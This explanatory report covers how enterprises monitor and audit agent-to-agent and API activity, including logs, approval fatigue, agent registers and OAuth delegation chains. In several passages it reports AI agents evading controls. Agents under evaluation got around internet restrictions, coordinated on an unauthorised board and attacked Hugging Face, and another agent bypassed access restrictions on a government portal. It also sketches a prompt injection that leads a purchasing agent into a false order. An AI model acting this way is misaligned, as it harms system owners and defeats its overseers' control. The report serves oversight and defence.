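# Monitoring and auditing software-to-software and agent-to-agent activity in enterprises

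## How programs and agents act on one another inside a company

Much of a company's daily work consists of programs sending requests to other programs. A web shop queries a stock system, and a payroll program sends payment instructions to a bank. Nobody watches these exchanges one by one, which mattered less when people had written down in advance what each program would do. Companies now also run AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by calling tools or other agents. An agent can place an order or change a customer record without a person having decided on that step beforehand.

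Monitoring activity between programs or agents means watching it in real time to notice and stop problems. Auditing it means reconstructing it afterwards from evidence, checking it against rules and assigning responsibility. Both depend on how one program gets another to do something and what record the exchange leaves.

### Calls, keys and service accounts

Programs interact through application programming interfaces (APIs). *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an API as a collection of commands that operate on data and so determine how two pieces of software communicate. A stock system's API might have one command to read how many units of a product are on the shelf and another to reserve some of them. The calling program sends the command with its arguments,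 such as a product number and a quantity, and receives a structured answer. The definition even covers a program that leaves a file of comma-separated values on a server for another program to collect.

Calls from outside the company usually pass through a gateway, a checkpoint that can record, inspect or stop each one. A company's own programs often call each other directly, as Chandramouli and Butcher note, so the gateway may have no record of those calls.

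The program receiving a request checks a credential to establish who is calling. An API key is a secret string that the caller sends with every request, and anyone who copies it can use it. A token is a pass, often short-lived, that an identity system issues. It can specify whom the caller acts for and what the caller may do. A certificate lets a program prove its identity cryptographically when it opens a connection. Chandramouli and Butcher describe companies that use all of these at once, along with older schemes, and recommend that a gateway translate them into one standard form.

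A program's credentials usually belong to a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes the most common arrangement, in which an administrator attaches the account to the machine that runs the program, and the program can then reach everything the account can reach. People and other service accounts with permission can also act as the service account. If a company manages these accounts carelessly, its logs become poor evidence of which program did what. Google Cloud warns customers that they may lose track of what each account is for as the number of accounts grows. Its audit logs record which service account made a change but not which application used the account, so if five applications share one account, the log entry doesn't show which of them made the change.

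Scheduled jobs are the oldest case of programs working with nobody present. Cron, the Unix program that starts other programs at set times, dates from 1975. Chandramouli and Butcher use a nightly job to show why service accounts are useful. The job touches many users' data, but no user is present when it runs. Each application it calls would therefore need an exception to the rule that a user must be present, and the permissions could be set wrongly in any of those exceptions. A service account gives the job an identity in the same system as the human users, so the company can apply its ordinary rules and audit to it. More generally, Chandramouli and Butcher want every server to check both the calling program and the end user on every request.

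Integrations between companies are nearly as old. Since the 1980s, buyers and suppliers have exchanged purchase orders and invoices as structured files, under standards for electronic data interchange (EDI). Someone at each company writes a mapping that specifies which fields in its own system correspond to which fields in the file. If a mapping treats single units as boxes of ten, every order comes out ten times too large. But the error is the same each time, and a person can find it by reading the mapping.

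### What an agent adds

An agent may have no such mapping to open. The program around the model, called the agent runtime, works in a loop. It combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into an input and sends this to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function, query a system or change something. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the input and sends everything to the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), draws attention to this repeated exchange between agent and model.

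The runtime's code therefore contains the loop and the tools, which show what calls the agent could make. The calls it actually makes, their order and their arguments depend on the request, the model and what earlier calls returned. A purchasing agent asked for laptops on Monday may query one supplier. Given the same request on Tuesday, with that supplier out of stock, it may query three and split the order. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one can inspect code and configuration before deployment, but not the behaviour that actually occurs.

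The arguments passed at each step matter as much as the order of the steps. An EDI mapping copies a quantity from one field to another, whereas a model generates the quantity again for each tool call from the text of the conversation so far. Unless somebody has added a check, no code guarantees that the quantity stays the same.

This freedom is limited because an agent can call only the tools its runtime offers, with the permissions its credentials carry. Deciding how tight to make these limits is difficult. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the permissions it needs. Booth and colleagues request public comment on how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but do not answer the question themselves.

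The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two open standards that recur in these systems, connects AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a stock lookup. The agent runtime acts as the host and opens a separate connection to each server.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for agents to hand tasks to one another, including across companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate work to that agent without a person arranging the handover.

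MCP and A2A have both spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, a fourfold increase within the year. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, says the protocol already runs in production in areas including supply chains and financial services. Both organisations have an interest in the standards, and download counts include automated rebuilds of the same program. These reports are good evidence that the protocols are common, but they only weakly indicate how much real work passes through them.

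### Logs, traces and audits

Programs can emit logs, metrics and traces. The usual definitions are in the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open standard and toolset for producing and collecting all three. A log is a timestamped message from a program, such as a line recording that the order system created an order at 14:02:11. It need not belong to a particular request, and it usually lacks context such as where the call came from. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as orders per hour or the share of requests that fail. The count of orders per hour still looks normal when one order among several hundred is wrong. A span records one operation, with its start, end, attributes and parent operation. A trace is all the spans that belong to one task and share an identifier, so somebody can follow a single request from system to system.

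OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. Engineers want it mainly to find faults. Monitoring uses the same data in real time. Auditing is for people who did not build the system and want to know, perhaps months later, whether the rules allowed a given action and who is responsible for it.

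Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can establish whether the system followed the rules and, if it did not, who has to answer for that. Auditability makes accountability possible, and a system has it when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of examining that evidence, so an audit of a system with poor auditability will establish very little.

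The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which follows almost directly from its definitions. The paper is more useful where it divides auditability into five dimensions, ranging from the recovery of actions to the integrity of the evidence.

Nian and colleagues argue that good observability does not by itself provide everything an auditor needs. They describe a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but leaves out approvals, caller identities and any guarantee that the records are intact. An engineer could debug with those records, but an auditor could not establish from them whether anyone had approved an order. These omissions seem to reflect the dashboard's purpose more than a technical limit. A company can add approvals and identities to its spans and store them so that it can detect later changes, which would let engineers and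 auditors use the same trace.

### Forty laptops

An invented case helps show where the records end up. Maria, an employee of Company A, asks its purchasing agent for 40 laptops. The purchasing agent deals with the sales agent of a supplier, Company B, and the result is an order for 400 laptops.

1. Maria types her request to the purchasing agent. Company A's agent runtime holds her words, her login and the time.
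2. The runtime sends the request, the agent's instructions and the list of tools to the model, and the model returns a next step: contact Company B. Company A's runtime holds this exchange, provided that someone has configured it to keep model inputs and outputs.
3. The purchasing agent sends a message over A2A to Company B's sales agent, which opens a task with an ID. Company A holds the message as sent, and Company B holds it as received. Both hold the task ID.
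4. The sales agent calls Company B's inventory tool over MCP to check the stock. Company B's runtime holds the call and the answer in the context of the whole conversation. The inventory tool's own log holds only the call that reached it.
5. The sales agent calls Company B's order tool, also over MCP, and the tool writes an order for 400 laptops into the order database. Company B's runtime holds the arguments of the call. The database holds the order, under the name of a service account.
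6. The sales agent marks the task as completed and returns a confirmation over A2A. Both companies hold a copy.
7. The purchasing agent reports to Maria that the laptops are on order. Company A's runtime holds that message, and Maria has it on her screen.

No single participant has the whole sequence, partly by design. Under MCP, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server can neither read all of it nor see into other servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The order tool receives a quantity but cannot compare it with Maria's sentence.

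A2A similarly limits what the calling agent can see of the other agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the calling side gets a card, a task ID and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Company A therefore cannot see steps 4 and 5. These limits are sensible, since a stock lookup does not need access to a purchasing conversation, but they leave the evidence spread across separate systems. Nian and colleagues regard such partial traces as a structural feature of work that spans several parties.

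An investigator would want to know who asked for the 400 laptops. Company A can identify Maria because she logged in, but Company B may not be able to. According to documentation that the A2A project published in 2025, before version 1.0, user identity belongs in the credentials sent with a message, not in the message itself. Company B's records might therefore name only Company A's purchasing agent.

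Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the user through agents and tools to a service. The database entry in step 5 records only the account at the end of that chain. To find out who acted, the investigator has to work back from that account to the sales agent, then to the purchasing agent, and finally to Maria.

The agents' permission to act is harder to establish than what they changed. The sales agent presumably had a valid credential for the order tool, so it could place orders. But the credential doesn't show whether anyone at Company B had agreed to let it book 400 laptops without a person's approval, or whether Company A had let its purchasing agent commit the company to a purchase of that size. The changes were a new order in Company B's database, perhaps some reserved stock, and possibly a bill for Company A.

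It is still unclear where 40 became 400. The purchasing agent's model may have written 400 in its message. The sales agent's model may have misread the message, or raised the number after the inventory tool responded. Or every message may contain 40, and the order tool may count in boxes of ten. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the quantity at each handover, which a basic log does not contain. Chandramouli and Butcher list a timestamp, a client identifier, the status of the request and response, and the endpoint as the minimum fields for API logs. With only those fields, the entry for step 5 would show that a known client called the order tool successfully at 14:02. The quantity is in the body of the request, so it is available only if someone decided to keep it before Maria asked for anything.

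## Why people can no longer review the traffic themselves

Even if both companies had recorded the quantity at every handover, somebody would still have had to find that order among everything else the systems did that day and compare 40 with 400 before the laptops shipped. People can rarely do this now because there are too many calls, the calls happen too fast, much of the work takes place between machines with no person watching, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

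### How many agents there are, and who can follow them

Large companies are quickly putting agents into regular use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but the flat result for smaller firms does not help it sell that advice, which makes the survey somewhat more believable.

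Use of MCP is harder to measure. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) reports that Salt Security, which sells protection for APIs and agents, found MCP components in 21.6% of its customers' systems in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. That is lower than hundreds of millions of downloads suggest, and companies that already buy API security are probably ahead of the average firm. Anthropic lists more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude assistant, so a company can often connect an agent to a common business tool without building anything.

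Security vendors often quote the ratio of machine identities to human ones. A machine identity is any service account, key, certificate or token that a program can use to log in. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts the average at 109 for every human, including 79 that belong to AI agents. The figures come from a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers that the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted in March and April 2026 for Palo Alto Networks, which sells software for managing such identities. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agent identities. This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that most large organisations have not yet scaled agents in any function. A few firms with very high numbers may have raised the average, or respondents may have guessed.

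Other estimates differ widely. Cabra, in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, gives 144 machine identities for each human one in the first half of 2025. Cabra's employer, Entro Security, counted identities in real company systems rather than relying on a survey, but it also sells security for them. Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026) contrasts a figure of 80 from the consultancy KPMG with one of 25 to 50 from an industry conference, and treats the disagreement as a sign of salesmanship, which seems a fair criticism of any exact figure. All of the estimates put machines far ahead of people. But they count identities, and an identity may make one call a year or a thousand an hour, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much activity there is to review.

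Salt also surveyed more than 380 technology and security professionals, and 86.4% said their organisations had agents. Only 12.5% said they could consistently track every stage of an agent's work, from the first instruction to the tools, APIs and results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a survey for the identity-software company Strata in which 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments.

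These tests are strict, since a company that can trace its purchasing agent perfectly but loses track of one old reporting tool fails both. The results therefore show that complete tracking is rare, not that most companies see nothing. Headlines can obscure this difference. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% cannot clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity. According to Security Point Break, which puts the sample at 228 IT and security professionals, 68% could not tell them apart "very clearly", so that group may include people who could do so fairly well.

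The answers also depend on the respondent's role. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 54% of top executives believed their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, but 61% of the practitioners who do that work disagreed.

Even where a company holds the data, it may not have made anyone responsible for reviewing it. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). Of these, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it.

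### The hours a full review would take

Take an invented company with 2,000 agents that each make 300 calls a day:

- 2,000 agents × 300 calls = 600,000 calls a day
- 600,000 calls × 20 seconds = 12,000,000 seconds, or about 3,333 hours of review a day
- 3,333 hours ÷ 8 hours per person = about 417 people reviewing without a break

The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 20 seconds a call, since at 10 seconds the company would still need 208 people. Growth matters more, because review hours rise in proportion to the number of calls. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey expected their number of agents to increase by 85% within twelve months. If the invented company's agents increased at that rate and each stayed as busy as before, it would need about 770 reviewers at 20 seconds a call.

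Twenty seconds is probably too little time to review a call anyway. A reviewer could see in that time that a call to the order tool has a product number, a quantity and a valid credential. To check whether 400 is the right quantity, the reviewer would have to find Maria's request, which is in another company's system. The company could have people read a random 1% of calls, which would take 33 hours a day, or about four people, but they would have only a one in a hundred chance of seeing the call that ordered Maria's laptops.

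### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Adding reviewers helps little if the damage is done before they finish reading. This problem is older than AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

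Knight's router split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. In late July staff began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so on the eighth server the switch started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when the parent order was full.

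From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails came from a separate set of orders, meant for trading before the opening, but the same installation mistake had caused them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

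After the market opened, the defective code processed 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw a large position growing in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when volume was high. The account also pooled positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the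 seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that either a second check of the installation or a procedure that fed the emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the episode. It also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The same comparison would catch the change from 40 to 400 in the laptop order.

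Knight's fault was at least easy to notice, because the software repeated one mistake millions of times. An agent that gets a single order wrong produces no such spike, and companies often take longer than 45 minutes to notice the error. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Report* (2026) presents a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, of 445 IT and security professionals. The Alliance reports that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or even days.

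### Steps that nobody sees

Maria sees her own request and, at the end, a message that the laptops are on order, and both look right. Everything in between passes only through software, and the final message may not repeat the quantity. Reading more slowly and carefully would not tell her anything more.

Each intermediate step can also look harmless on its own. The order tool receives a well-formed request from an agent that is allowed to place orders. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, Goli (2026) warns that several permitted steps can combine into an outcome nobody intended, and that one agent's output can become another's input across system boundaries.

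Goli also describes an extreme case of unseen agent activity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got around the controls on their internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack. At 20 seconds an item, one person who knew about the board would need about 389 hours to read it. This was a test of AI models, far removed from ordinary purchasing, so it doesn't show how often business agents do such things, but it does show how much traffic can build up where nobody is reviewing it.

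Investigators face the same difficulty after an incident. Palo Alto Networks' incident response team investigated more than 750 major cyber incidents in 2025, and in 87% of them it needed evidence from at least two sources to establish what had happened. Some complex cases required as many as ten sources.

### Approval by habit

A company can restore human review by making the agent ask for approval before it acts. The most detailed data on this approach come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which for a long time asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking, since most of the requests are for safe, routine commands and a careful user would approve nearly all of them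 too.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

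At 20 seconds a call, a reviewer in the hypothetical company would review 50 calls in 17 minutes and about 1,440 in a day. If the reviewers' attention declined as the testers' did, even 417 reviewers would let most of the dangerous calls through.

That comparison warrants caution. Employees might take more care than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Low stakes might explain why the testers did badly overall, but they explain less well why they got worse as the session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check.

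The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different design, so this rate does not measure safety, but it does suggest that people read the plans. Asking Maria to confirm "400 laptops from Company B" is closer to showing her a plan than to asking whether the agent may call a tool, and she would probably notice the quantity.

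Many users reduce the number of permission requests or switch them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Users also seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Some of that increase may be because the agent had earned their trust.

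Companies also drop human approval by policy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. These figures reflect managers' beliefs about their own teams, and they cover chatbots and predictive tools as well as agents. Among companies that had deployed AI fast, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. The article's outside comment comes from the head of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI projects.

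*Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a shift away from relying on automated checks alone. The news site VentureBeat asked companies with autonomous agents whether they let the agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year. The share who said yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may reflect a change in who responded as much as a change in opinion, and 56% is still a majority.

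### When automation leaves the better record

One could argue that automation makes oversight easier, because software records exchanges that people often didn't. If Maria had ordered by telephone, the only record of what she said might be a note on a supplier's pad. The agents exchange written messages with times and quantities, and a company can keep all of them. The SEC could report how many emails and parent orders were involved in Knight's failure, a level of detail that would be hard to recover from 45 minutes of shouting on a trading floor.

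Software can also review more traffic than people can. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the testers, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that the other 11% get through. If 60 of the invented company's 600,000 daily calls were dangerous, people who performed like the testers would miss about 52 of them and the automatic check would miss about 7. Seven a day may still be far too many if one of them can delete a customer database, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the Splunk survey, 86% of respondents said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster. But 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and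 resolve, partly because they spent time double-checking the agents' output.

The reply holds if the records contain what a check needs and something examines them in time to act. Knight met neither condition. One part of its order system had registered that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router, and the people who received the 97 emails did not treat them as warnings.

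Goli describes two incidents with very different timing. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. In the other incident, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got past access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

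A complete record can also look normal during an attack. Security Point Break recounts that in August 2025 attackers stole the tokens that a sales chatbot called Drift used to reach customer databases, and over about ten days copied data from more than 700 organisations. Because the requests carried valid tokens belonging to a known program, a reviewer could have read a log of every request and found nothing suspicious, unless they also knew how much data the chatbot normally needed.

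## Finding every agent and recording on whose authority it acts

A reviewer could notice that the Drift chatbot was copying too much data only if they knew that the chatbot existed, what it was for and how much data it normally needed. A company can keep these facts in a register of its agents. For each action, it also needs to log both the agent that acted and the person or organisation it acted for.

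### Looking for agents that nobody registered

Employees can connect an agent to company data in a few minutes without telling anyone, so a register that relies on people reporting their agents will be incomplete. The company also has to search for agents that nobody reported.

The list of token grants is usually the easiest place to start looking for agents. When an employee connects an outside agent to company email or documents, the identity system typically records which application got access, for which user and with what permissions. An administrator can export the list and look for AI products. The list leaves out agents that use an API key or an employee's password, and agents that employees authorised in a service outside the company's identity system. Many agents can also appear as a single grant if they run inside the same approved application.

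Network logs show which machines contact model providers. A server that sends requests to a model every few minutes all night is probably running an agent, while a laptop that does so during office hours may belong to somebody using a chatbot. Tool servers are harder to spot. MCP messages have a recognisable format, but encryption hides it unless the company decrypts the traffic at a gateway. If an MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, their messages may never cross the network. Traffic from an agent that a software supplier runs in its own cloud doesn't cross the company's network either.

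Invoices and expense claims can reveal agents that the other records miss, such as one that a marketing team pays for with a department credit card. Model providers often break down usage by API key, which may help identify the program using each key. But bills arrive after the agent has been used, and they don't separately list free services, agents included in an existing subscription or models running on the company's own hardware.

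Device-management software can search laptops for agent programs, browser extensions and the configuration files in which agents list their MCP servers. The search finds local tool servers that don't appear in network logs. It doesn't cover personal devices or agents in the cloud, and a configuration file shows that somebody installed a server but not whether anyone uses it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from August 2026, warns that agents on employees' machines make a central register hard to maintain.

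The overlap between two discovery methods gives a rough estimate of how many agents have not yet been found. For example, if token grants reveal 120 agents and device scans reveal 80, with 40 on both lists, the scans found one third of the agents known from grants. If they also found one third of all agents, the total is about 80 × 3 = 240. The two methods together found 120 + 80 − 40 = 160, so about 80 remain.

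This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of being on the other. In practice, grants tend to reveal cloud agents and scans tend to reveal local ones, so the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. Agents that neither method can detect bias the estimate downward. The estimate is still useful for deciding whether to keep searching.

### What the register should contain

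NHIMG, an industry site about machine identities, recommends that each entry link a program to the credential it holds, the identity that credential represents and the resources it can reach. It argues that names and tags alone aren't enough to base an access decision on. That seems right, since an administrator can't tell from a tag reading "purchasing bot" which key to cancel.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team connects to an existing service account with broad permissions because it is short of time. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent had no named sponsor, and nobody had declared or enforced limits on what it could do on its own. The example shows why a register needs more than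 technical fields.

An entry for Company A's purchasing agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | purchasing-agent | Matches the name in tokens and logs |
| Owner | Daniel, head of purchasing, with a named deputy | Gives investigators someone who answers for the agent and can stop it |
| Purpose | Buys office equipment at employees' request | Lets a reviewer recognise activity that doesn't belong |
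| Acts for | The employee who made the request | Shows that each log entry should also name a person |
| Credentials | One short-lived certificate, no API keys | Tells administrators what to cancel |
| Permissions | May request quotes and place orders up to $50,000 | Gives auditors a rule to compare with actions |
| Connections | Finance agent, approved suppliers' agents | Makes an unexpected connection visible |
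| Expiry | 30 June 2027 unless the owner renews it | Removes agents that nobody maintains |

At $1,200 a laptop, Maria's 40 would cost $48,000 and fit within the limit, while 400 would cost $480,000. But the register only describes the limit, so the agent can exceed it unless a gateway or an ordering system enforces it. Without that enforcement, the entry can only help an auditor establish a breach afterwards.

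What counts as one agent is less obvious. The purchasing agent may run as ten copies at busy times, and each copy may start a subagent to compare prices and shut it down a minute later. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that standards specialists have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. A company can reasonably do both by keeping one lasting register entry for the purchasing agent and logging a separate identifier for each run. Registering every subagent by hand would be impractical, but if the company recorded only the software, an investigator could not tell which of the ten copies placed the order.

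Registers also go out of date, so administrators can compare the entries with active credentials every month. A credential without an entry may belong to an unknown agent. If a registered agent shows no recent activity, the company may need to retire it.

### When the log names the wrong party

Even a complete register is of little use if agents don't act under their own identities. A shared API key, like a shared service account, hides which agent made a call, so the register can only narrow the search to the agents that hold the key.

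An agent that uses an employee's login leaves a more misleading record. Maria might give the purchasing agent her password, or run it on her laptop under her own account. When the agent reserves $480,000, the budget system logs that Maria did it. The entry looks complete, so an auditor has no obvious reason to doubt it.

NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. According to the post, this undermines non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence of an action that the person who took it cannot credibly deny it. Maria may get the blame for something her agent did, or she could order 400 laptops herself and say the agent did it.

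OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use a system on someone's behalf, can produce either kind of record. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates Maria, the receiving system cannot tell the agent from Maria within the rights the token grants. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can see that the agent is acting for her.

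The company can restrict an impersonation token to one system, a few minutes or a single use. That may be adequate for access control, but the company may still be unable to tell from the token whether Maria or her agent acted.

### Token exchange, step by step

Suppose that Company A also has a finance agent, which reserves money for purchases. Before ordering laptops, the purchasing agent has to contact the finance agent on Maria's behalf. Company A's authorization server, the system that issues its tokens, can arrange this through token exchange:

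1. Maria signs in, and the purchasing agent's runtime receives a token that identifies her. This will be the "subject token".
2. The runtime also holds a token that identifies the purchasing agent, the "actor token".
3. The runtime sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one. The request specifies where it will use the new token (the finance agent) and what permission it wants (reserving money).
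4. The server checks both tokens and the company's rules. Maria's token may contain a "may_act" field naming a party allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the agent making the request.
5. If everything is in order, the server issues a token that names both Maria and the agent. The runtime attaches it to its call.
6. The finance agent checks the token and logs both names.

A token in the common JSON Web Token format is a short piece of structured text with a signature. Decoded, the one from step 5 might read:

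```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company-a.example",
  "aud": "https://finance-agent.company-a.example",
  "iat": 1796652000,
  "exp": 1796652300,
  "scope": "budget.reserve",
  "sub": "maria@company-a.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent"
  }
}
```

The fields at the top give the issuer and the intended recipient, or "audience". The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds since 1970, five minutes apart. "Scope" is the permission. The outer "sub", for subject, is Maria, on whose behalf the purchasing agent is making the call. "Act", for actor, is the purchasing agent itself. If the server had signed the token without the "act" field, it would be an impersonation token, and the finance agent would see only Maria.

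That can happen by accident. In the Jones et al. example of impersonation, the program leaves out the actor token. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation either, because the authorization server decides whether to put both parties in the new token. The finance agent might also receive a correct token but log only the "sub" field. The reliable test is to send a harmless request through the whole system and read the entry in the last log.

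The token also shows only what Maria's agent may do, not that she asked for this particular action. As long as the runtime holds her token, it can request more tokens in her name, including for steps she doesn't know about. The scope in the example would also permit reserving 400 laptops instead of 40.

OAuth has an extension for more detailed permissions, Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST's post describes as a response to coarse scopes. Company A could use it to issue a token for at most 40 laptops. This helps only if the number comes from Maria's confirmed request and the receiving system checks it. If the agent's model writes the number into the token request, the same mistake that leads it to order 400 laptops could also get it a token for 400.

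### Chains of several agents

The finance agent now has to record the reservation in Company A's ledger, so it makes an exchange of its own. It submits the token it received, together with a token for its own identity, and gets a token for the ledger. The main fields would be:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://ledger.company-a.example",
  "scope": "budget.reserve",
  "sub": "maria@company-a.example",
  "act": {
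    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Maria is still the subject. The actors are listed from latest to earliest, so the finance agent is making the current call and the purchasing agent acted before it. An auditor who finds these fields in the ledger's log can trace the request to Maria without opening the other systems' logs.

Under RFC 8693, the ledger must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the call. Earlier actors in this history are "informational only". The ledger can allow the finance agent to reserve money for Maria, but it must not refuse a request on the grounds that the purchasing agent, or some less trusted agent, was involved earlier.

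Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website and the purchasing agent follows them. It asks the finance agent to reserve money for a false order, and the finance agent passes on a properly formed request. The ledger approves the request because it comes from an authorised actor. The chain will help investigators later, but it doesn't stop the payment. To do that, Company A would need an earlier check, such as one in the finance agent on what the purchasing agent may request.

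The restriction has a plausible benefit, because if earlier actors counted towards access, an agent with few permissions might gain more when a powerful one had handled the request before it. The RFC also gives a recipient little basis for trusting the history. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC permits nested actors but has no common rules for building, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. For example, the RFC doesn't settle whether an agent that makes two exchanges in a row should appear twice, so an auditor cannot assume that three entries mean three agents.

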